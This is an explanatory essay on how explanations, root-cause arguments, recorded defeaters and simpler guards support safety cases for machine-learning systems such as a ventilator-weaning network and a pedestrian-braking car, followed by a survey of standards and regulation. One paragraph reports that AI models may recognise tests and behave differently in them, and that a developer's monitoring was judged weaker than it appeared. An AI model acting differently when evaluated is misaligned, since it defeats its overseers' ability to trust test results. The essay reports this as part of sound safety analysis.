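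An explanation used as reassurance in a safety case must be much more accurate than one used to choose a test. If a heatmap suggests that a network relies on letters at the edge of an X-ray, engineers can cover the letters and run the network again. The new result is the evidence, so the heatmap's accuracy no longer matters. An explanation offered as reassurance is harder to confirm because it has to be true of inputs that nobody has examined.

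Specialists appear to draw the same distinction. Fresz and colleagues (2024), in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, interviewed 15 experts on explainable AI and certification. They concluded that explanation methods can help developers find biases and failures but will probably have a limited effect on certification, because certifiers need complete and correct information about a system.

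### A network that predicts when a patient can breathe unaided

The fullest published example comes from intensive care. Patients who cannot breathe on their own may need a ventilator, which pushes air through a tube in the windpipe. Doctors may have to put the tube back urgently if they remove it too early, but leaving it in too long prolongs the patient's discomfort and risk of complications such as pneumonia.

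*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) includes part of a safety case for a network that predicts whether a ventilated patient will be ready to have the breathing tube removed within the next hour. The network uses inputs such as heart rate, oxygen levels and ventilator settings. The safety requirement is that the prediction be timely.

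Jia and colleagues trained six kinds of model on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. A convolutional neural network scored 0.923, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression and a decision tree, which people can read directly, scored 0.827 and 0.808. Jia and colleagues would prefer a readable model that performed about as well, but the network scored almost 0.1 higher than the better of these two, so they chose the network and explained it afterwards.

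Some patients in the training data had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of having it removed. Including them might teach the network to call patients ready too soon, so Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without. Overall accuracy hardly differed. They then picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The network trained without these patients correctly predicted that the test patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off it.

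To find out which training patients had contributed to the mistake, they used influence functions. These estimate how the error on a test patient *t* would change if a training patient *z* counted slightly more:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the network's error on a patient, ∇L shows how that error changes with the network's weights, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. A positive result means that giving *z* more weight would make the prediction for *t* worse. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients were failed removals, and among the most influential failed removals, more were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore left these patients out.

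This is weak evidence for a decision that affects every later prediction. If failed removals made up a fifth of the training data, we would expect about three among 15 patients picked at random. The analysis also covers only one test patient. A more direct test would be to take new patients whose tubes doctors had removed too early, and count how often each network had predicted they were ready.

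Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method, to find which inputs the network relies on. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for a real patient with its activity for a reference patient. Their reference was an artificial patient with the lowest recorded value of every input. Averaged over the dataset, the five most important inputs were the depth of sedation, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians found this ranking sensible, and it agreed with a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

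But a ranking can look sensible even when the network relies on a shortcut. Staff choose the ventilator's mode, and they may switch to one that supports spontaneous breathing because they already plan to remove the tube. A network trained on their records could score well by detecting that decision rather than the patient's readiness. Either way, the mode would rank highly and clinicians would approve of the ranking. Engineers could check for this by testing the network on patients whose staff have not yet changed the mode.

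**Robustness.** The network gave one 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, where anything above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. Jia and colleagues found three similar patients whom the network scored as ready to come off the ventilator, at 0.44, 0.36 and 0.17. Each differed from the woman in at least five inputs. Jia and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, since no trivial change had reversed the prediction, but three examples cannot rule out that a smaller change would. All three patients were also on a different ventilator mode from hers and had passed a spontaneous breathing trial. These differences make clinical sense, but we would also expect them if the network mostly followed decisions that staff had already made.

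In outline, the results enter the safety case like this:

- Claim: the network meets the safety requirement.
  - Claim: the data are complete, accurate, balanced and relevant. (Not developed.)
  - Claim: the choice of model weighed performance against explainability.
    - Evidence: the scores of the six models.
  - Claim: training took account of the safety requirement. (Partly developed.)
    - Evidence: the influence of the failed removals.
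  - Claim: verification and validation show that the network meets the requirement.
    - Claim: the software is technically sound. (Not developed.)
    - Claim: the network performs well.
      - Evidence: the scores of the six models.
    - Claim: the network is robust. (Partly developed.)
      - Claim: the method for finding counterfactuals is a reasonable choice.
      - Claim: the counterfactuals show robustness for one patient.
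    - Claim: the network relies on clinically valid factors.
      - Claim: DeepLIFT is a reasonable choice.
      - Claim: clinical evidence supports the ranking.

For both counterfactuals and feature attribution, the argument separates the choice of method from the result, so an assessor can object that DeepLIFT is unreliable without disputing any medical facts.

Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. One problem is that researchers do not agree on how to judge the methods. For example, plain gradients and Grad-CAM both passed the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues, but of the two, only Grad-CAM ranked among the most reliable methods in a later comparison on satellite images. Explanations describe what a model does, but clinicians still have to decide whether it should do that. Explanations also have to be redone whenever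 the model changes. Jia and colleagues would add other evidence, such as automatic searches for bugs in the code and mathematical proofs of robustness. They also expect that hospitals will often need clinical trials before using such a system, and their own had not been used on patients.

### The explanation needs an argument of its own

An assessor who receives a heatmap can fairly ask why anyone should believe it. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, wrote a reusable argument that addresses this. Its top claim is that a model is interpretable enough for a stated purpose. The claims below it are about five things:

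- **Method:** it explains what people need to understand, and is faithful enough to the model.
- **Time:** people get the explanation when they need it.
- **Setting:** they can get it where they work.
- **Audience:** it reaches the people who have to act on it.
- **Format:** those people can understand it.

Ward and Habli apply this to a system from the AI company DeepMind that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and a referral. Specialists already work in roughly this order, so they can compare the map with the scan and then judge whether the diagnosis fits the map. In the clinic, they see the map with every diagnosis, and it is in a form they know.

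Neither network is interpretable, so a specialist cannot find out why the first one drew a boundary in the wrong place. But the map is better evidence than the text a driving model writes, because the second network bases its diagnosis on the map, whereas the path Alpamayo generates can be largely independent of its text.

The claim about method is especially important for driving models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator and follows written instructions. The paper lists commentary on the traffic as one of SimLingo's five functions. Using that commentary as an explanation would require a further claim that it is faithful, with evidence from interventions.

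Ward and Habli warn that an explanation can mislead even when it closely matches a model's outputs. It may not capture what caused the output, a quite different explanation may match just as well, and a tiny change in the input may produce an entirely different explanation.

Engineers and investigators need an explanation after a failure, so the pedestrian-braking car has to store the data they will use to produce one. This includes the camera images, the detector's outputs and a record of anything that the guard against unfamiliar images discarded.

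### Arguing that the cause is gone

After a failure, the safety case has to do more than explain what happened. It has to give grounds for believing that the failure will not happen again. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 papers on safety cases and describe a form of reasoning for this purpose, which they call a root-cause argument. It has five parts:

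1. Record the failures that people observed.
2. List rival hypotheses about the cause.
3. Run tests whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is right.
4. Make a change that removes the cause.
5. Show that the change worked and that the systems in use have it.

This is abductive reasoning, or inferring the explanation that best accounts for the evidence. Lee and colleagues warn that it relies on expert judgement and is prone to confirmation bias. They give the example of software that kept crashing after long use. Engineers suspected a memory leak, corrupted data or overheating. They changed how the software managed memory, and the crashes stopped. That supports the memory leak explanation, but if installing the update had also involved restarting an overheated machine, the restart might have stopped the crashes instead. To find out, the engineers would need to run the old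 and new versions side by side, on similar machines, for long enough that the old one would normally crash.

Here is how the argument might work for the pedestrian-braking car, with invented results. Before any failure, the relevant part of the safety case is short:

- Claim: within 50 metres, the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians.
  - Evidence: results on test images that played no part in training.
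  - Assumption: a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next much more likely.

The car then fails to brake for three pedestrians in a month. The 7% figure may still be correct, but the recordings show that the detector missed each person in image after image, so the assumption is wrong. Engineers reconstruct the scenes and test five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts | Result |
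|---|---|---|
| Chance | Failures at all times of day | All three happened in the hour before sunset, when the car meets 4% of its pedestrians |
| Dark coats | A lighter coat ends the misses | The misses continue |
| A dirty lens | Cleaning it ends the misses | The misses continue |
| The guard discards correct detections | The log contains discarded detections | It contains none |
| Poor detection of backlit people | Raising the sun ends the misses | The misses end |

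The engineers retrain the detector with 5,000 extra images of backlit pedestrians and, for comparison, train a second copy with 5,000 extra images of ordinary ones. In 40 reconstructed scenes, the old detector misses 31 pedestrians, the second copy misses 29 and the retrained detector misses none. The safety case now has a new branch:

- Claim: the car brakes reliably for pedestrians with the sun behind them.
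  - Claim: poor detection of backlit people caused the three failures.
    - Evidence: the tests of the five hypotheses.
  - Claim: retraining removed this weakness.
    - Evidence: results for all three detectors in the 40 scenes.
    - Defeater: the fix removed only the tested cases.
      - Answer: no misses in 300 new encounters.
  - Claim: retraining did not make the detector worse at anything else that matters.
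    - Evidence: a repeat of the earlier tests, including those for cyclists at night and for ghost braking.
  - Claim: every car in use has the retrained detector.
    - Evidence: software records from the fleet.

The defeater is serious because the engineers used the 40 scenes to find the problem and may have chosen training images that resemble those scenes. To answer it, people who have not seen the training images should design the new encounters. They should vary the road, the season, the angle of the sun, and the pedestrian's height and clothing. Forty images of one woman crossing the road count as one encounter.

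The 300 encounters would support a limit of 1% on the miss rate if there were no misses, but with six misses the true rate could be almost 4%. That might still be much better than the old detector, but the engineers would have to find out what the six misses had in common, or keep the car from driving itself in the hour before sunset.

They can also test whether they have described the weakness correctly. If the problem is low contrast between a person and a bright background, the old detector should also miss people standing in front of headlights at night. If both the old and the retrained detector miss them, the fix has dealt with one triggering condition but left the functional insufficiency in place.

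Even fully answering this defeater would support a claim about only one cause. Other faults could still produce the same failure, as with Waymo's school-bus repair.

### Writing down the doubts

Safety engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but often without recording the questions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at Adelard, recommend putting two kinds of defeater into the safety case itself. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as a recording of the car failing to brake for a backlit pedestrian. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as the discovery that the simulator draws glare unrealistically. The claim might still be true, but the simulator results would no longer show it.

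An explanation of a failure can rebut a claim in a safety case or undercut the evidence for it. Finding that a detector misses people with the sun behind them rebuts the claim that it finds pedestrians in all permitted light. Finding that a network can identify which hospital an X-ray came from undercuts the evidence from a high score on images from those hospitals.

Bloomfield and colleagues would like to calculate how much confidence remains in a claim once engineers have considered every defeater, but they acknowledge that such calculations are still a research topic. In many cases, engineers work on each defeater until they judge that it is no longer a significant source of doubt. That judgement can be wrong, so somebody else should be able to follow the reasoning later.

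Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording defeaters. After reviewing 46 papers, they listed 16 things the record should contain, such as who found the defeater, which part of the system it affects, what assumptions lie behind it and what risk remains after the fix. A defeater can stay open, or engineers can accept it as a residual risk.

Their main example is a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight. The drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals from other aircraft to detect anything it might hit. The safety case assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. But when the sensors disagree, the drone can switch back and forth between "avoid" and "ignore", much as Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman in Tempe. The card records this in 15 of 100 test missions. The proposed remedy is to limit the camera's movement so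 that the camera never points too close to the sun.

Filling in the card shows that the remedy addresses only some of the causes. The description also lists radar clutter and partly hidden objects, and keeping the camera away from the sun doesn't help with either. The card records that the remedy is unavailable on some drones and that a risk of missed aircraft remains. An assessor who read only "sensor disagreement: mitigated" would have learned none of this. The card correctly lists the status as open.

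Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters are too vague to be useful, and amount to "unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", which a form cannot prevent. In defeater hacking, a company records many minor doubts that it can easily answer and leaves out the serious ones. They have tried the cards on examples but have not yet studied whether the cards help other teams find more problems, so the argument for using them rests mostly on common sense.

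### How much weight should the explanation carry?

Burton's causal model offers one answer, because it treats explanation as a way of connecting different kinds of evidence. Burton sorts the evidence for a safety case into four categories:

- direct measurements of the failure rate
- tests of particular weaknesses in the model
- measures that catch errors during operation
- measures that prevent weaknesses during design, such as better training data

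Engineers set a target for each property they measure, and infer from the results that the whole system is safe enough:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and E₂ ≥ VT₂ and … and Eₙ ≥ VTₙ) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

Each E is a measured result, such as the share of backlit pedestrians the detector finds, and VT is its target. λ is the system's failure rate, and AC is again the agreed share of acceptable outputs. The arrow stands for an inference from evidence, not a proof. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible.

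Engineers who know the causes of failure know which properties to measure, so they make a smaller leap from the evidence to the claim that the system is safe. Heatmaps and similar tools have only a supporting role. Burton places them among the tests for weaknesses, but notes that they may not directly measure anything that leads to a failure.

Causes also matter for the measures that catch errors during operation. If such a measure catches a share DC of a given kind of error, then

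remaining error rate = original error rate × (1 − DC)

Suppose the detector misses 2% of backlit pedestrians, and a comparison with radar catches 90% of those misses, leaving 0.2% undetected. Now suppose the car instead assumes that a pedestrian seen a moment ago is still there. This might catch 90% of all misses, because most of them last for one image, but it would catch almost none of the backlit pedestrians, whom the detector never found. An engineer who used the overall figure of 90% would badly underestimate the danger at sunset. Burton therefore wants a separate argument for each kind of error.

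### Relying on a safeguard instead

Bloomfield and Rushby propose surrounding the network with simpler safeguards, called guards, that engineers can specify and check in the conventional way. They prefer to base the safety case on these guards rather than on any understanding of the network.

This works well when the guard can do its job without machine learning. A drone may use an unexplained network to fly if a conventional navigation system keeps it inside a permitted block of airspace, and nobody has to know why the network steered it toward the boundary. Sometimes designers can make such a guard possible by changing the task, such as by running a driverless shuttle on its own track instead of in traffic.

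Guarding a car on an ordinary street is much harder. A guard can check whether a planned path would hit any object in the car's model of its surroundings, but if the perception system has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path that would hit her. The guard therefore needs its own way to perceive the street. Conventional emergency braking can provide this without a complicated network, but it brakes abruptly and may give false alarms. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite American tests in which such systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A more sophisticated guard would need machine learning, which engineers would also have to assure.

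Using two different systems helps, but it is difficult to say how much, because some situations are hard for both. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers, as in a nuclear power station. The normal controls run the plant, a second system intervenes if conditions approach a limit, and a separate, highly assured system can shut the plant down. The second system is useful even if it is imperfect, because it reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown.

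The Tempe crash is a good argument for guards. In most of Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking that Uber had switched off would have saved the woman, even if nobody knew why Uber's software kept reclassifying her. Unlike a root-cause argument, a guard can also protect people from failures that nobody has discovered yet.

But explanations help engineers choose the guard. If they know that low sun makes the camera-based detector fail, they can add radar, which does not depend on sunlight. A second camera with a differently trained network would look like an independent check, but low sun could make both detectors fail at once. An assessor should ask for tests of the guard in the conditions that make the main system fail, which is possible only if someone has already identified those conditions. For the pedestrian-braking car, the strongest safety case would contain both the root-cause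 argument and a radar-based guard, in case the engineers are wrong about the cause.

Developers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, find it harder to produce either an explanation or a dependable guard. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a report that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed this argument in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and unpublished examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Good behaviour in tests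 could not provide the missing confidence, since Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Developers can argue from limited capabilities without explaining why a model behaves as it does, but this argument weakens as models become more capable.

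## What kinds of explanation do standards and regulators ask for?

The makers of the pedestrian-braking car might find out why it misses backlit people just so they can fix the problem. Where they sell the car largely determines whether anyone can require them to find the cause and show the results. Voluntary standards have the most detailed requirements about causes, while the binding rules leave more to the company and its assessor.

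Voluntary standards can matter in court. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that a structured safety argument now counts as the state of the art, because international rules require one before regulators approve an automated vehicle. A company that has one therefore runs less legal risk if somebody claims its vehicle was defective.

### Voluntary standards and guidance

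ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, requires engineers to keep looking for triggering conditions and unknown dangers after the car goes on sale. They would have to add low sun to their list of triggering conditions even if they first noticed the problem in traffic.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It describes failure as a chain, much like Burton's, that starts with a triggering condition (quoted in Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026, *Output Type Before Quality*). Developers who follow the specification have to look for the faults, insufficiencies and errors along this chain in their safety analysis. The specification also treats explainability as a property that affects safety. Its list of analysis techniques includes counterfactual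 analysis and causal Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached, but developers don't have to use a technique just because it is listed.

In the York guidance, AMLAS, causes become relevant when a network fails its tests. Paterson and colleagues describe how developers analyse the conditions in which the network broke a safety requirement, then decide whether to change the robustness requirements and collect more data. They could do this for low sun without knowing what happens inside the network. AMLAS is free and voluntary, but it has influenced policy and industry guidance in the defence, healthcare and automotive sectors.

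UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and Koopman was its principal author. It requires a safety case but leaves the company to choose the methods behind it. According to a comparison that Loba and colleagues cite, companies can read ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, as letting them write the safety argument just before deployment, whereas UL 4600 encourages them to build the product around the argument. A company that collects its evidence first tends to build the argument around whatever it already has. If it has heatmaps, for example, it may well end up arguing that heatmaps are the evidence the safety case needed.

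### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It voted twice on the same technical requirements because the countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition of approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

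Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has existed since the June vote, but it does not bind carmakers until a country makes it part of its own law. According to NHTSA, a country may adopt all or part of it, and a country that cannot adopt it must give the forum its reasons in writing.

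WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require companies to run an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, record safety-relevant data and monitor the car in service. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This gives explanations a larger role than a list of tests would. Stopping for a dummy on a track is not enough to pass, because the company also has to argue that the car will stop for people it did not encounter in testing.

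Companies may also have to explain causes after an incident. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, commented on the draft in February and listed determinations of root cause among the things companies would have to report. It also objected to a provision that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", arguing that no driving system can avoid every collision. Applying that provision would require deciding what caused a collision.

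In May, the engineering body SAE International proposed a procedure for collisions during approval testing (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). The manufacturer would have to provide a root-cause analysis. If the automated system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer would also need evidence that it had dealt with the causes before approval. The proposal resembles Lee and colleagues' root-cause argument but does not mention ruling out rival hypotheses.

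Guidance proposed the same month was less demanding about cars already on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), companies would analyse every reported occurrence, but could close one without carrying out all the corrective actions they had identified. That is reasonable when another driver hit a stationary robotaxi, but it would be a poor way to handle the case of the backlit woman unless the company also recorded why it decided not to change the detector.

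Regulators are still deciding how to handle end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing an action. In October 2026, Japan warned that such systems are hard to see into, that their failures can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find root causes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). In later replies, also summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, governments and industry broadly agreed that Regulation No. 185 can cover these systems and that explainability and root-cause analysis are important. They have not yet settled what would count as an adequate explanation. Japan now wants to explore explainability as a basis for finding causes and correcting them, which could lead to amendments or new guidance.

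### National law and aviation

The European Union already has binding rules for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving these vehicles. Their role is to understand and reduce the risks, not to establish blame or liability. Much of the system depends on further regulations, and in June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

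Separating causes from blame could make a practical difference. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that American courts could treat a company's internal safety analyses as admissions, and wants legal protection for them. A company that shares this worry has a reason to describe causes vaguely, with wording like the "and/or" in Waymo's explanation of the construction-zone failures, though Waymo may have had an innocent reason for using it.

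The United States has no approval step at which a regulator would read a safety case. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and measurable. In January 2025, NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics for standards on automated driving performance "do not yet exist" (quoted by the Alliance). In July 2026, the agency said it was speeding up work on the first such standards, according to Streetsblog.

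A performance standard is a form of output verification. NHTSA could require a car to stop for a dummy with a bright lamp behind it, without requiring the manufacturer to explain how its detector works. But whoever writes that test must first know that backlighting causes failures. They would learn this from investigations of earlier failures, and the test would then apply to every manufacturer, including those that had never looked for the problem.

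NHTSA is also updating the voluntary guidance it last issued in 2017, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Possible chapters include safety cases and the monitoring of cars in service, and the public can comment until July 2027. Crash reporting, however, is compulsory. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly, according to a notice in the Federal Register. Recall filings are also compulsory, but Zoox was able to file one about heavy smoke with the box for the cause left blank.

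The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has considered who needs an explanation more carefully than most regulators. The second version of its machine learning guidance, from March 2024, separates explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who need to know how the system produced its results, from explanations for pilots and other users, who need information they can understand and act on in time. The guidance is not law, but in November 2025 the agency published a formal proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation as a step towards regulation.

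### Nineteen criteria and six kinds of method

Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, think many companies that want to supply evidence about causes choose the wrong method. They collected passages from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 that call for explanatory evidence, directly or by implication. From these they wrote 19 criteria covering seven stages of a system's life.

They then judged six kinds of method against every criterion. They class two of these, structural causal models and causal tracing, as causal. A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations stating which variables determine which others. The other four methods are SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactual explanations and the reasoning traces that driving models generate. A method scores 2 points if its kind of output satisfies the criterion, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it cannot.

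The score depends only on the kind of output a method produces. SHAP, for example, produces a ranked list of features, which doesn't show how one event caused another. It therefore scores 0 on a criterion that requires a chain of causes, however well it is implemented.

Hazard identification, the first stage, has four criteria. The right-hand column shows how they might apply to the pedestrian-braking car, with invented figures.

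| Criterion | What engineers might have to show |
|---|---|
| A directed chain of cause and effect | Low sun leads to weak detection, then a missed pedestrian, then no braking |
| A measured size of effect | Low sun raises the miss rate from 2% to 20% |
| Control for confounding, meaning other factors that could produce the same pattern | The increase remains when the pedestrians wear the same coats |
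| A list of triggering conditions | Low sun, oncoming headlights, a dirty lens |

A structural causal model satisfies all four, so it gets 4 × 2 = 8 points out of a possible 8. The best of the other methods, counterfactual explanations, gets 3. On the first criterion, for instance, a counterfactual earns only partial credit because it shows one path at a time. The gap between the two groups is

(best causal score − best other score) / maximum score = (8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

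Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at a stage if the gap is at least 30%. Their published totals give these results for the seven stages:

| Stage | Best causal method | Best other method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Data management | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −50% |
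| Verification | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Monitoring during operation | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Incident investigation | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |

Causal methods are necessary at three stages by this measure. No method scores higher than SHAP for setting requirements or for verification. Reasoning traces score higher than both causal methods at model development, but only on one criterion. Structural causal models are the only method that never scores 0 on any of the 19 criteria, while Grad-CAM scores 0 on 14.

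Researchers mostly study the other methods. Priyadershi and colleagues looked at two surveys of explainable AI for automated driving, one covering 84 papers. SHAP was the most common method, and structural causal models did not appear at any stage in either survey. If their reading of the standards is right, most research on explaining automated driving has not produced the evidence safety engineers need at those three stages.

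### When they fitted a causal model

The scores show what a method could deliver if it worked. Priyadershi and colleagues tested what three of the methods deliver in practice, using 1,996 recorded drives and an NVIDIA driving model that generates written reasons for its actions. They compared the model's behaviour on the original images and on copies altered in seven ways: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors. Each drive had about 39 altered versions, at different severities.

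Programs built the causal model by searching the results for statistical dependence between variables and drawing arrows where the evidence was strong enough. They repeated this with ten different splits of the data. Brightness, darkness and noise were connected to changes in the planned path every time, but fog, rain, motion blur and blocked sensors never were.

Priyadershi and colleagues used a much simpler calculation, comparing the path planned from the clean images with the path planned from the altered ones, and found that all seven kinds of alteration had an effect. The missing arrows were therefore mistakes. Relaxing the statistical threshold from 1% to 5% restored the arrow for fog, but the other three were still missing even at 10%. They think the test was too weak, because those three alterations had smaller effects and each appeared in fewer than a tenth of the rows.

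A mistake like this could be dangerous in a safety case, because an assessor who sees no arrow from rain to the planned path may conclude that rain is harmless. The causal model would still get full marks for listing triggering conditions. The scoring depends only on the kind of output a method produces, so a model with every arrow reversed would also get 8 out of 8.

Finding the cause of a particular failure went no better. A learned diagnosis used later effects to infer which alteration had caused a failure, as an investigator might after a crash. It was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always naming the most common alteration.

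One example shows how all three methods can fail together. As the car approached a stop signal at low speed, a change in brightness shifted its planned path by more than twice the threshold for the worst quarter of cases. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible factors. The causal model could identify brightness from the researchers' label for the alteration, but no such label exists after a real accident, and the anomaly the model found by itself was a symptom further down the causal chain. The driving model's written reason did not change, but this is weak evidence because Priyadershi and colleagues picked the example from cases in which the reason stayed the same.

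Across similar cases, SHAP ranked the true alteration among its top five factors 52.9% of the time. It might have done better with a better model, because the statistical model it was analysing accounted for only about 12% of the variation in how far the paths moved.

Priyadershi and colleagues sensibly conclude from their results that a method of the right kind can still give wrong answers. Although SHAP is the wrong kind of method, they would let engineers use it to identify possible causes, provided that the safety case does not present SHAP's ranking as the main evidence of cause and effect.

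### Do the three verdicts hold up?

Priyadershi and colleagues both wrote the criteria and did the scoring. They correctly found that all three verdicts hold if any one score changes by a point, but this is not a very demanding test. If an outside expert scored the causal model one point lower and its best rival one point higher, the gap would fall to 25% for incident investigation and about 17% for data management, both below the 30% threshold. The gap for hazard identification would still be 37.5%. Priyadershi and colleagues plan to have two or three outside raters score the methods without seeing the original scores, and have promised to downgrade any verdict that the raters dispute.

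Commercial interest does not seem to have influenced the scores much. The reasoning traces from NVIDIA's driving models satisfied only 3 of the 19 criteria.

A more serious problem is the meaning of "causal". ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an analysis of causes and effects, and Priyadershi and colleagues take this to mean causes in Pearl's sense, which requires knowing what would happen under an intervention. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Safety engineers have written cause-and-effect analyses for decades without using Pearl's mathematics. Fault trees distinguish causes from effects, as does a careful written explanation of how low sun leads to a missed pedestrian.

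Five of the criteria go beyond the wording of the clauses behind them: two of the four for hazard identification, two of the three for data management, and one of the four for incident investigation. By that count, the documents best support the verdict on incident investigation, although Priyadershi and colleagues rank hazard identification first.

Still, there is good reason to prefer the stricter reading, because a paragraph that blames low sun can be fluent and plausible when the real problem is dark coats. An assessor needs evidence that would have come out differently if dark coats were the cause instead of low sun, and Pearl's definition requires it. The criteria are therefore better as advice about what good evidence looks like than as a guide to what the standards oblige a company to provide.

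The line between causal and other methods is also less sharp than the scoring suggests. In 2020 Heskes and colleagues published causal Shapley values, which use a diagram of causes to calculate the effect of deliberately setting a feature's value. A year later Wang and colleagues introduced Shapley Flow, which scores the arrows in such a diagram instead of the features, so its output is not a ranked list. Both methods need somebody to supply the diagram, so neither can be used to discover the causes. Priyadershi and colleagues are therefore right about ordinary SHAP, but not about every method that can be built from Shapley values.

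Their labels also obscure the most useful result of their experiment. They describe the comparison of clean and altered images as correlational, and treat its success as a simple screening method beating a causal one. But they altered the images deliberately and kept the rest of each recording the same, which is an intervention. The difference it makes to the path is a causal effect by Pearl's definition, at least for artificial rain and fog. The method that failed searched a large table for patterns to rediscover causes that the experiment had already revealed.

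Direct experiments like this can meet the study's criteria, although they are not among its six methods. If the makers of the pedestrian-braking car ran their simulator tests of low sun on several hundred scenes, they could measure the size of the effect, control for confounding and trace the chain of causes. They would have to repeat the tests with headlights, rain and a dirty lens to build a list of triggering conditions, and the list would include only conditions they had thought to test.
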